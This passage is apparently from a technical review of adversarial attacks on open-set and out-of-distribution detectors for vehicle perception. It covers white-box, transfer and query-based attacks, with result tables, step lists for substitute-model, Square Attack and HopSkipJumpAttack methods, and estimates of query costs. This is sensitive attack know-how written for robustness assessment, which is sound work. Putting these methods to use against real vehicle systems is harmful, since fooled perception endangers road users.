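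Enevoldsen and colleagues attacked the maximum logit of a small network trained on 20 classes of TinyImageNet, with the other 180 classes as unknowns. The AUROC without an attack was 0.83. An informed attacker, in their terms, knows whether each image came from a known class. This attacker raises the scores of unknown images or lowers the scores of known ones, and does not alter the rest.

| Informed attack | One step | Many steps |
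|---|---|---|
| False familiarity | 0.12 (ε = 0.07) | 0.01 (ε = 0.07) |
| False novelty | 0.34 (ε = 0.04) | 0.06 (ε = 0.07) |

The figures are AUROC, so an informed attack with many steps could reverse the ranking almost completely with either aim. The budget of 0.07 is about 18/255, more than twice the common 8/255. For false novelty, part of the improvement from one step to many may come from the larger budget.

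An uninformed attacker does not know which images are unknown and applies the same kind of attack to every image. In this setting the order reversed, and false novelty lowered the AUROC more than false familiarity did. Raising logits was so easy that the scores of known images rose along with those of unknown ones, which largely preserved the ranking. Lowering logits affected known images more, probably because they contain more familiar features to suppress, so the scores of the two groups became mixed.

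This reversal arises partly because AUROC ignores the threshold that a vehicle's developer set beforehand. The one-step attack raised the median unknown image's score above those of 99% of the unaltered test images, so any ordinary threshold would accept at least half of the altered unknowns. Each of those images gets the same score whether or not the attacker also alters the known images. The attacker's lack of information about the classes therefore gives a system with a fixed threshold little protection against false familiarity. To show this, an assessor has to report the share of unknown objects accepted at that threshold alongside the AUROC.

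Someone who alters one particular object is probably at least partly informed, because even without the class list they could reasonably guess that it includes cyclists and leaves out office chairs. The term "uninformed attack" better describes interference with everything a camera sees.

The researchers also tested whether an object's reaction to an attack could serve as a rejection score. They attacked each image and measured how far its maximum logit moved. This score had an AUROC of 0.81, slightly below the 0.83 for the maximum logit itself. The two scores were strongly correlated, so the reaction appeared to add little to the maximum logit.

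### Which aim is easier in newer tests

In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) ran 40-step white-box attacks with both aims and three budgets. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for the softmax score on a network trained on CIFAR-10 and for the energy score, log Σ exp(zᵢ), on a network trained on CIFAR-100.

| Score and known classes | Aim | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
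|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, CIFAR-10 | False familiarity | 57.8 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Softmax, CIFAR-10 | False novelty | 68.4 | 48.7 | 27.9 |
| Energy, CIFAR-100 | False familiarity | 47.4 | 22.7 | 5.2 |
| Energy, CIFAR-100 | False novelty | 48.8 | 20.5 | 2.1 |

False familiarity was clearly easier in the first case. In the second, the two aims were close, and false novelty had the larger effect at the two higher budgets. The energy score alone does not explain this difference, because on CIFAR-10 it was also much more vulnerable to false familiarity than to false novelty (3.2% against 20.8% at the highest budget). The budget had a large effect everywhere. Attacks weakened the detector at 2/255 and nearly reversed its ranking at 8/255, so a study that stopped at 2/255 would have found only the weakening.

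*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) provides a clearer exception. It studies networks that represent uncertainty about their weights and use the spread of the predicted probabilities to detect unfamiliar inputs. Making unknown images look certain proved harder than making known images look uncertain. Even so, an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 nearly removed the difference between known and unknown images. The argument about one logit and many therefore applies well to the maximum logit, but an assessor should test both aims on the score the vehicle uses.

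### Imitating a class to beat OpenMax

Raising one logit may not be enough against OpenMax, which checks the whole pattern. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested it with an attack that moves an image's logits f(x) towards a target pattern t by repeatedly reducing

½ ‖t − f(x)‖²

The attack used two kinds of target. The first assigned a value of 100 to the desired class and −100 to every other class. The second was the desired class's mean activation vector, the average pattern that OpenMax uses for comparison. The attack started from 12 images and tried to get each one labelled as each of the other classes in a 1,000-class network. Each attempt stopped when OpenMax gave the desired label or after 500 steps.

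| Starting images | Aiming at the class | Imitating the class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Eight photographs of known classes | 64.5–91.0% | 97.2–100% |
| Four artificial images that OpenMax rejects | 72.9–81.8% | 94.7–98.2% |

The percentages show the range of success rates across images. Only the second row tests false familiarity, because the photographs already belonged to known classes and the attacks on them tested confusion between those classes. The artificial images were two generated patterns and two fields of random noise, not realistic unknown objects such as chairs.

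Against an ordinary softmax classifier, attacks aimed at the class succeeded in at least 99% of attempts for every image. OpenMax thus resisted an attacker who ignored how it worked, but that advantage disappeared once the attacker imitated the patterns it checks for. The required changes were usually tiny. After the imitation attack, the photographs averaged at least 0.99 on a visual similarity scale where 1 means identical.

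Because the attack stopped at its first success, some of the new labels had low probabilities. For example, a photograph of a stingray became a "goldfish" with a probability of only 28.9%. An OpenMax system that also rejected inputs whose highest class probability was low would have caught that image, although the attacker could have run more than 500 steps or aimed for a higher probability.

Rozsa and colleagues conjectured that an attacker without access to OpenMax's stored class means could do nearly as well by copying the average logits of several correctly classified images. If so, keeping the means secret would do little to stop an attacker who can read the logits for their own images.

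Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Threats to Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition in Wireless Networks*, attacked OpenMax in a system that sorts radio signals. Their threat model included only false familiarity. The share of unknown signals recognised as unknown fell from 23.3% to 1.3%. The system had already accepted more than three quarters of the unknown signals before the attack, so most of its errors did not come from the attack.

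### What white-box results imply for a black-box attacker

The experiments by Enevoldsen and colleagues and by Rozsa and colleagues are both white-box. Their measurements are dated, since one used a small network on one dataset and the other a much older classifier with a dozen images, but better networks have not removed the weakness they found. Mirzaei and colleagues trained on a random 60% of CIFAR-10's classes and treated the rest as unknown. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, separated known from unknown images with an AUROC of 96.8%. This fell to 1.6% when a 1,000-step white-box attack altered both kinds of image by up to 8/255.

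White-box results also limit what a black-box attacker could gain, because someone who has the parameters could use any altered image that a black-box attacker finds. With the same aim and budget, the best possible black-box attack therefore cannot do better than the best possible white-box attack. Lorenz and colleagues call the white-box threat model strictly stronger for this reason.

This limit applies to the best possible attack, but an experiment measures only one particular attack. A poorly designed white-box attack can fail where a black-box attack succeeds. The limit is also uninformative when the white-box attack does severe damage. If it lowers the AUROC to 0.01, a black-box attack could still do anything from no damage to almost as much. A white-box test is most useful to an assessor when a strong attack, designed for the score in question, does little damage.

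White-box and black-box access can lead to quite different results. With white-box changes of 8/255, Stoica and colleagues reduced the AUROC of one version of their defended detector on CIFAR-10 from 84.7% to 54.3%. Black-box attacks could not reliably degrade it within the same budget and needed much larger changes to succeed. Stoica and colleagues do not name the black-box methods or give figures for them, so the result is weak evidence that the detector would resist a determined attacker who lacks access to its parameters.

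## Attacking through a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on a substitute model and applies it to the target. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, consider this close to a realistic threat because the attacker needs no access to the target's parameters and applies the perturbation only once.

### The four steps

A transfer attack proceeds as follows:

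1. The attacker collects images similar to the target's training images.
2. They train a substitute model on those images, using either existing labels or labels that the target supplies.
3. They run a white-box attack such as FGSM or PGD on the substitute.
4. They submit the altered images to the target.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits Papernot and colleagues with the first substitute-model attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the attack strictly, allowing the attacker no queries to the target while preparing it. Other work allows queries during preparation. An outsider can easily download street photographs but may have no way to get a vehicle's labels for them, so an assessor should check which definition a study uses.

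If the attacker can get labels, a few may be enough. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SemiAdv*, ask the target to label a few hundred photographs, each only once. The substitute then guesses labels for the rest. It averages its own predictions over several altered copies of a photograph, for example resized or cropped ones, and sharpens the average:

pₖ → pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Setting T to 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which gives the substitute a more definite label to learn from. Attacks computed on such substitutes succeeded more than 90% of the time.

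*DST* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) trains the substitute without photographs. A generator network turns random noise into images x, and the substitute S learns to copy the target T by reducing d(T(x), S(x)), the difference between their outputs. The generator learns to increase that difference, so it keeps producing images on which the two models' outputs differ. The attacker must run all these images through the target, so someone who can only watch a vehicle drive past cannot use the method.

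The method also worked less well on harder tasks. When the target returned its probabilities, attacks succeeded on 64–72% of handwritten digits, 47–58% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and about 32% of images from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

### Why a perturbation carries over, and what weakens it

Two models trained on similar images tend to use similar features, so a change that raises a logit in one model often raises it in the other. A linear approximation shows how much of the effect survives. Suppose the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the substitute's logit. Let a be the share of the target's total absolute gradient that lies at pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign. The target's logit then rises by about

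(2a − 1) · ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ|

where gⱼ is the target's gradient with respect to pixel value j. In the earlier example of an office chair, a white-box attack (a = 1) raised the maximum logit from 3 to 6.1. A transferred attack with a at 0.7 would raise it by only 1.24. Random noise has an a of about 0.5 and achieves almost nothing.

The transferred attack would leave the chair's score at 4.24, below the threshold of 6, but it would succeed on a chair that already scored 5. An attack that transfers weakly therefore succeeds mostly on objects that the target model had nearly accepted, so the baseline should include each object's score as well as the decision.

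Differences in architecture, training data or image preparation tend to reduce the agreement between gradients. An attack that takes many small steps can also reduce it, because the steps may exploit details of the substitute that the target does not share. Attackers try to prevent this by looking for perturbations that still work after small disturbances. One method in the driving review searches for a perturbation whose close neighbours all fool the substitute too. Another averages the gradient over randomly shifted, rotated or noisy copies of the image.

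### The attack by Wang, Zhang and colleagues

Substitute models had already worked against ordinary traffic-sign classifiers. *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps* (2021) cites a method by Gao and colleagues with a success rate of 92.8% on German signs. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-Set Recognition* (Gong and colleagues, 2020) included transfer attacks in its tests of face recognition and person re-identification systems, and found both kinds vulnerable. Those systems match people across photographs rather than sorting objects into classes.

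Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical black-box adversarial attack on open-set recognition*, applied the approach to open-set classifiers with driving in mind. They argued that white-box attacks cannot work well against driving systems whose developers keep the model and data confidential. They first divided existing datasets to imitate an open-set environment. In such a division, a type of sign that the classifier never saw in training serves as the unknown object. They then trained a substitute model, computed perturbations on it and applied them to the target.

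The new element was dynamic convolution in the substitute. An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and uses the same weights for every input. A dynamic convolution layer stores K kernels and mixes them afresh for each input x:

W(x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Wₖ

Here Wₖ is one of the stored kernels. A small extra network computes the mixing weights πₖ(x) from the input, and the weights add up to 1. With two kernels, the layer might use 80% of the first and 20% of the second for a round sign, and the reverse for a triangular one.

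Wang, Zhang and colleagues used dynamic convolution in the substitute to make the perturbations transfer better, and believed they were the first to do so. It might help because a substitute that changes its kernels with the input behaves a little like a collection of related networks, so the perturbation depends less on any one of them. Or the extra flexibility might make the substitute a closer copy of the target. Comparing two equally accurate substitutes that differed only in this layer would help distinguish these explanations.

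The attack was tested on four public datasets. On one of them, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, it cut accuracy on known classes from 99.8% to 9.81% and AUROC from 97.7% to 48.8%, so the classifier's rejection score no longer separated known signs from unknown ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as similar in strength to white-box attacks, but that comparison holds only for the white-box attacks they used. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, white-box attacks aimed at the rejection score did far more damage, although on a different dataset. The headline figures also omit how large the changes were and how much training data the two models shared, both of which can strongly affect the result. The result may not carry over to debris on the road, because an unfamiliar sign looks much more like a known class than an office chair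 does.

### Transfer to undefended models in the tests by Shao and colleagues

Shao, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning*, mainly propose a defence, but they also attacked an undefended network for comparison. The network was a ResNet-18 with an OpenMax layer to reject unknowns. They trained it on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and used the other four as unknowns. The table gives percentages averaged over three random choices of known classes.

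| Dataset and measure | No attack | Transferred FGSM | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, accuracy on known classes | 96.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| SVHN, AUROC | 91.3 | 52.8 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy on known classes | 93.3 | 35.7 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 80.0 | 51.3 | 52.8 |

Shao and colleagues used substitutes with different architectures from the target (a ResNet-34 for SVHN and a VGG-13 for CIFAR-10), but trained them on the target's own training data. Access to that data is a strong assumption, because a vehicle developer may hold millions of private images. An outsider who has to use public photographs instead will probably get a substitute whose gradients agree less with the target's.

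The changes were also large. FGSM had a budget of 0.3, more than nine times the common 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change of that size is easy to see. PGD took five steps of 0.01, which can change a pixel value by at most about 0.05, or 13/255. PGD did almost as much damage, so FGSM's larger budget added little.

On CIFAR-10, transfer weakened PGD, as expected. Accuracy stayed above the 13.0% left by the white-box version. On SVHN, the transferred attack was stronger, leaving an accuracy of 29.4% compared with 39.3% for the white-box version. This difference may be due to chance, because the transferred figure varied by about 14 points between splits. If not, the white-box attack was weak.

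Together, the two 2022 experiments show that an attacker could disable the rejection step of an undefended open-set classifier without access to its gradients, at least under favourable conditions. They provide little evidence of how often an outsider would succeed against a current driving system.

### What an AUROC near 50% means

An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. Suppose two known objects score 7 and 4 and two unknown objects score 6 and 5. The known object scores higher in two of the four known-unknown pairs, so the AUROC is 50%. The score no longer separates known from unknown objects, but the ranking is not reversed. A reversed ranking would give an AUROC near 0.

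The AUROC does not show which error a vehicle would make. With its threshold at 3, the system in this example accepts all four objects, including the two unknown ones, which is false familiarity. With the threshold at 8, it rejects all four, so it would treat a cyclist as unknown, just as it would a chair. The AUROC is the same in both cases.

The attack by Shao and colleagues raised the classification loss, using the correct label for known images and the model's own predicted label for unknown ones. In both cases the perturbation moves the image away from its present class and often towards another, so images from the two groups can end up with similar scores. The results probably ended near 50% because the attack does nothing specific to rank unknown images above known ones.

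### Aiming the transfer attack at the rejection score

An attacker could instead use the substitute's rejection score as the objective in step 3. White-box attacks with this objective can nearly reverse the ranking, so a transferred version should be able to do more harm than an attack on the label if both models use similar features to judge whether an object is familiar.

The substitute's score may not agree with the target's. A substitute trained only on the target's labels gets no information about how strongly the target responded. Even the target's probabilities leave out the overall level of the logits, which the maximum logit score measures. The substitute may still learn the right direction, because raising the features of a known class should increase an object's familiarity score in both models. But the attacker cannot tell when the target's score has crossed the threshold, and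 so would have to use the whole budget.

In 2025, Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested whether attacks with this objective transfer between their own detector, HALO, and another called ATD, both adversarially trained. They tested each detector on images altered to attack the other. The table gives HALO's AUROC in per cent for perturbations computed on ATD and on HALO itself.

| Known and unknown classes | Aim | No attack | Transferred from ATD | Direct |
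|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | False familiarity | 85.7 | 78.3 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | False novelty | 85.7 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | False familiarity | 67.8 | 62.4 | 43.1 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | False novelty | 67.8 | 63.4 | 43.9 |

The transferred attacks did about two fifths of the direct attacks' damage when CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes, and about one fifth when CIFAR-100 did. Neither aim transferred clearly better. The transferred attacks may be weaker partly because HALO derives its score from the softmax probabilities, while ATD uses a separate network to judge whether an image is familiar.

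These AUROCs are well above the figure of about 50% that Shao and colleagues reported, but the comparison doesn't show which objective is stronger, because the targets in the earlier test had no defence. A fair comparison would keep the target, substitute and budget the same and change only the objective. It should report accept and reject decisions as well as AUROC. An attack that raised only the scores of unknown objects could leave AUROC at 70% and still get more of them accepted than a label attack that reduced AUROC to 50% by lowering the scores of known objects.

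### Transfer without the training data in 2025 and 2026

The most systematic recent evidence comes from deepfake detection. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of manipulated images. They used each detector to create adversarial versions of 2,000 manipulated photographs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested these on all the other detectors.

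The attacker wants a manipulated face to pass as authentic, so the attack must push the detector's score across a threshold in one direction, much as in false familiarity. But these detectors were trained on manipulated images, while an open-set classifier is normally trained without examples of unknown objects.

Two attacks almost always succeeded against the detector that supplied the gradients, but they fooled other detectors much less often. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods, fooled another detector on an average of 7.2% of the images that detector had caught before the attack. CW-EOT, which averages over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, fooled another detector on 19.5% of such images. It also pushes the score past the threshold by a margin, so the random changes may not be the only reason it transferred better.

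Mamede and colleagues then estimated how much the success rate of transferred attacks rose when the two detectors shared one property and the others were held fixed. The table gives the increases in percentage points.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of manipulated training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
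| Type of architecture, but not the exact one | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The last row compares convolutional networks with transformers, the newer type. Switching a detector from one type to the other lowers an attacker's success rate by only a few percentage points, though that is a fair share of averages as low as 7.2% and 19.5%. The row for training images supports the doubt about Shao and colleagues' tests, because sharing those images made a large difference to one of the two attacks.

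The result on pretraining is more troubling for developers, because many systems start from the same few published models. In *RAID* (2025), a test of seven detectors of AI-generated images, perturbations transferred mostly between detectors from the same family of architectures. They transferred well between detectors built on CLIP, a published model pretrained on images and text. Perturbations computed on two other detectors succeeded against other detectors at most 34.5% and 18.5% of the time. Road systems that share a published model such as DINOv3 could have the same weakness, even if their developers keep the road images secret.

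A model can be seriously vulnerable even if attacks on it have a low average success rate. Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one altered version of a photograph fooled the target, using only substitutes that had a different architecture and lacked the target's full set of manipulated training images. This happened for 64.5% of photographs on average. For most targets, 30 substitutes met these conditions, and using two attacks with each produced 60 versions of every photograph. If the versions had succeeded independently, even a 5% chance for each would have meant that at least one worked for 95% of photographs, so some photographs must have been much easier to attack than others.

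An attacker who can place only one altered object in front of a vehicle does not get 60 attempts, and without feedback cannot know which version to choose. If the attacker picks a substitute at random, the chance of success is closer to the average than to 64.5%, although a well-chosen substitute would do better. The 64.5% figure is more useful as a warning to an assessor who has tried one substitute and found little transfer. The test also did not use wholly unfamiliar data, because the substitutes could share the target's pretraining and all the detectors learned from the same wider collection of faces.

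Mamede and colleagues report that Serrano, Umlil and Thomas found attacks on deepfake detectors still worked when both the model and the dataset differed. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested detectors that judge an image by how well a generative model can rebuild it, an idea related to the reconstruction scores used to detect unknown objects. These detectors remained highly vulnerable to transferred perturbations even when the attacker knew neither their training data nor their method.

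Researchers still disagree about how to choose the substitute. *Defense That Attacks* argues that models trained to resist attacks make better substitutes. If so, the adversarially trained models used by Shao and colleagues were a good choice. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared 68 defended models on CIFAR-10 and found no consistent link between a substitute's own robustness and how well its perturbations worked on other models. The correlations for nine attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. The two papers could both be right if having some defence helps but its exact strength does not matter. Until this is settled, assessors should test with both defended and undefended substitutes, including at least one built on the same published model as the target.

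## Attacking through repeated queries

In a query attack, the attacker submits an altered image to the target model, reads the output and uses it to choose the next alteration. The attacker can therefore see whether each alteration works, whereas someone who prepares a perturbation on a substitute model cannot tell beforehand whether it will work on the target. A query attack needs no substitute or training data, but it can take thousands of queries. The number depends heavily on whether the target returns scores or only a label.

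### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who can read scores can measure how an objective F, such as a logit or the rejection score, changes with each pixel value. *ZOO* (2017) measures each slope from both sides:

∂F/∂xⱼ ≈ [F(x + h·eⱼ) − F(x − h·eⱼ)] / 2h

Here eⱼ changes only pixel value j, and h is a small number. Estimating each slope takes two queries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries, and an attack with 40 steps would need about 246,000. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. *ZOO* avoids measuring the whole gradient by updating one randomly chosen value at a time.

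Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead changed all the values at once in random directions:

g = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a pattern of random noise, σ is its scale and n is the number of pairs. A direction's weight in the sum is positive if it raises F and negative if it lowers F. Fifty pairs take 100 queries.

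This estimate is rough. With 3,072 values and 50 pairs, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.13. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, and a random guess gives about 0.02. In the earlier example, a white-box attack raised the office chair's maximum logit by 3.1. One full-budget step using the signs of this estimate would raise it by about 0.4, if the gradient's values are spread like random noise. Several smaller steps, each using new random directions, work better because the errors partly cancel while the components along the true gradient add up.

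Ilyas and colleagues tried to make a network label photographs as a class chosen at random from 1,000, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 13/255).

| What the target returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

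An attacker who sees only labels can make many slightly altered copies of an image and use the share that receives the desired label in place of a probability. Each copy requires a query, which explains much of why this attack needs more queries than one that sees probabilities.

Newer estimators need fewer steps. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reports an attack on a small network for handwritten digits that succeeded up to 5.92 times as fast as the basic *ZOO* method.

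### Searching at random with Square Attack

An attacker can also use scores without estimating a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, proposed a random search that works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour value by the full budget ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose at random whether to raise or lower each colour within it by ε.
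3. Query the target and keep the new square only if the objective has improved.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

Square-shaped changes work well against convolutional networks because a square completely fills more of the small neighbourhoods that the kernels cover than scattered pixels do. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

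With a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of images for each of three ImageNet networks. The median numbers of queries were 24, 11 and 1. A median of 1 means the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. These figures are far below the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues reported, largely because any wrong label counted as a success here.

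Square Attack can also reveal weaknesses that a gradient attack misses. A handwritten-digit network trained to resist max-norm changes kept 36.0% accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 2.5 and 100 random restarts. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. The network's gradients were a poor guide to its weaknesses, a problem known as gradient masking. An assessor with full access to a vehicle's model therefore still has reason to run a query attack.

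### Following the boundary with labels alone

Far from a decision boundary, a returned label tells a decision-based attacker very little, because small changes all produce the same label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, therefore keep the search at the boundary:

1. Start with any image that already gets the desired decision, however different it looks from the original.
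2. Move it towards the original by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary, and stop just on the desired side.
3. Add small random changes to this image and query the target for each. The average of the changes, counted as positive if they keep the desired decision and negative if they lose it, estimates the direction that leads away from the boundary.
4. Take a step in that direction, then return to step 2.

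The image keeps the desired decision throughout and looks more and more like the original. Ten queries in step 2 locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting interval. Step 3 uses 100 queries in the first round and more in later ones.

The table shows how large a change the attack still needed for the median image, in steps on the 255-step pixel scale. A value of 8 corresponds to the common budget of 8/255.

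| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, one chosen class | 34 | 7 | 3 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| ImageNet, one chosen class | 84 | 56 | 23 |

An attacker who sees only the model's labels can therefore find a small perturbation with far fewer queries than the 2.7 million used in the earlier label-only attack. Forcing one particular label on a large image still takes many queries.

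### What a reject option changes

An open-set system adds one label, "unknown", and one boundary, where the rejection score s(x) equals the threshold τ. A decision-based attack can follow this boundary like any other. To cause false familiarity, the attacker could start with a photograph of a car, which the system accepts, and move it towards the photograph of the office chair as long as the system still returns any known class. To cause false novelty, the attacker could start with an image that the system rejects and move it towards a photograph of a cyclist.

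False familiarity resembles an attack that aims for any wrong class, because every known label counts as success. But it also resembles an attack that aims for one chosen class, because the attacker must first find an accepted image, which may be far from the chair. The number of queries needed could therefore fall anywhere between the table's figures for these two kinds of attack. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) found that perturbing unknown images produced the attacker's chosen class up to four times as often as perturbing known ones, so an unknown object is not necessarily a harder starting point.

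Chen and colleagues suggest that an added "unknown" class for uncertain inputs could make decision-based attacks less effective, because it widens the boundary between classes. If an attacker gradually blends a photograph of a cyclist into one of a car, an ordinary classifier might change its label when the car makes up 50% of the blend. A system with a reject option might return "cyclist" up to 40%, "unknown" from 40% to 60%, and "car" above that. The reject option would then make it harder to pass off one known class as another, which now takes a 60% blend instead of 50%, but easier to make a known object seem unknown, which takes only 40%.

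How much the system reveals about its score also matters:

| What the system returns | Seeking false familiarity | Seeking false novelty |
|---|---|---|
| The rejection score for every input | The attacker can raise the score step by step | The attacker can lower the score step by step |
| The score for accepted inputs only | The attacker has only labels until the attack succeeds | The attacker can lower the score until the system rejects the object |
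| A known class or "unknown" | The attacker has only labels | The attacker has only labels |

If the system returns the rejection score, the attacker can use it as the objective in Square Attack or in a gradient estimate. Other scores may be less useful. For example, if the system returns softmax probabilities but rejects objects based on their maximum logit, the attacker may raise the top probability without bringing the object closer to acceptance.

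If a system returns only the label "unknown", without a score, an attacker can't see how close an object came to the threshold. The attack then takes more queries, but the attacker can still find the threshold because the label changes there.

### Tests on systems that can reject

The clearest test comes from speaker recognition. In *Who is Real Bob?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked systems that compare a voice with several enrolled speakers. In the open-set version of the task, the system accepts the best-matching speaker only if their score reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the voice. This is equivalent to thresholding the maximum logit.

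The FAKEBOB attack on speaker recognition had access to the scores but not to the threshold. A system could still reject the input if the desired speaker's score was the highest but fell below the threshold, so FAKEBOB first estimated the threshold and then used random-direction gradient estimates to push the score above it. It succeeded 99% of the time on three open-source systems, including on the open-set task. Attacks on a commercial speaker recognition system succeeded every time and took fewer than 2,500 queries on average. Microsoft's open-set service returned no scores, but perturbations transferred from other models could still fool it.

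There is little evidence from images because researchers have usually tested open-set and OOD detectors with gradient attacks. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), for instance, used Auto-PGD, a gradient attack, to search for the highest confidence an altered unknown image could reach. Stoica and colleagues did run black-box tests, but gave no query counts.

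The results for ordinary classifiers suggest what a query attack could do to an image system with a reject option, but they do not measure it. An assessor could measure the effect by running Square Attack on the rejection score and HopSkipJumpAttack on the accept-or-reject decision, starting from objects that the system handles correctly in the baseline. The useful result is the share of decisions that change after, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

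### Object detectors and BlackCAtt

An attacker can cause more kinds of error in an object detector than in a classifier, because a detector outputs a list of boxes. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) presents BlackCAtt, an attack that can remove a detection, change its label or add a false detection. It first looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the detection when the rest of the image is masked, then adds noise to only those pixels. With the YOLO detector, about 62% of these sets extended outside the object's box, so in those cases the detector relied partly on the surroundings.

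The basic versions of BlackCAtt need only boxes and labels. The table compares the success rates of two of these versions with that of simple noise on YOLO, using everyday photographs and the same limit on visible change.

| Effect | Noise everywhere | Noise around the box | BlackCAtt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the detection | 0.3% | 10.0% | 28.4–32.7% |
| Change its label | 0.1% | 4.4% | 17.2–21.8% |
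| Add a false detection | 0.6% | 23.1% | 49.8–53.3% |

Random noise is a weak baseline, and BlackCAtt's advantage is less clear against attacks that use scores. Navaratnarajah and colleagues gave each method up to 3,500 iterations and let BlackCAtt use scores too. They limited the overall size of the change Square Attack could make, and let Sparse-RS, another random search, alter at most 0.5% of the image. Each cell gives the success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

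| Effect | Square Attack | BlackCAtt, same limit | Sparse-RS | BlackCAtt, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 27.7% (274) | 22.8% (261) | 76.9% (432) | 58.2% (133) |
| Change label | 5.4% (840) | 1.4% (702) | 5.6% (930) | 4.6% (204) |
| Add | 79.2% (107) | 68.3% (42) | 88.2% (104) | 65.3% (56) |

BlackCAtt succeeded less often than the standard attacks but made less visible changes. Its query counts leave out the search for the important pixels, which takes about 2,125 more queries per image. Including these, removing a detection under the 0.5% limit takes about 2,260 queries, five times as many as with Sparse-RS. The attacker can reuse the search results for other attacks on the same image, but this saves few queries on a road, where every frame is different.

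These tests used images with exactly one detection, whereas a road scene usually has many. In a small test on images with several detections, BlackCAtt's success at removing detections under the 0.5% limit fell from 58.2% to 16.0%, and that of Sparse-RS fell from 76.9% to 13.0%. These figures appear in the supplementary results, although the main text describes the results as similar to those for single detections. Success also depended on the type of detector. On RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, most of the score-based attacks added a false detection more than 80% of the time, but almost none changed a label in even 3% of cases.

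None of these detectors had an "unknown" class. Removal is the closest equivalent to false novelty, since the object's score falls below the detector's threshold. The consequence may be worse, because the planner receives no box for a removed object, whereas it would still receive the position of an object rejected as unknown.

Few such tests have used driving systems. In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gao used black-box gradient estimation to attack traffic sign detection and classification, and found that even minor perturbations could cause errors. Gao also noted a lack of black-box research on these systems.

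### When an attacker could make enough queries

The same attack can take minutes or decades, depending on where the attacker gets the outputs. The table compares an online image service, a perception unit on a workbench and a vehicle on the road. The online rate is the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service allowed, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. The other two rates are assumptions of ten images a second for the unit and, as before, one attempt every five minutes for the vehicle.

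| Access | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 2.7 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | 33 seconds | 6 minutes | 25 hours |
| Unit on a workbench | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 75 hours |
| Moving vehicle | 3.5 days | 35 days | 26 years |

An online service is the easiest target to query, but querying it is relevant only if the vehicle uses the same model or a closely related one. The cost is modest. Ilyas and colleagues quote one service's 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 predictions, at which 10,000 queries would cost $24.

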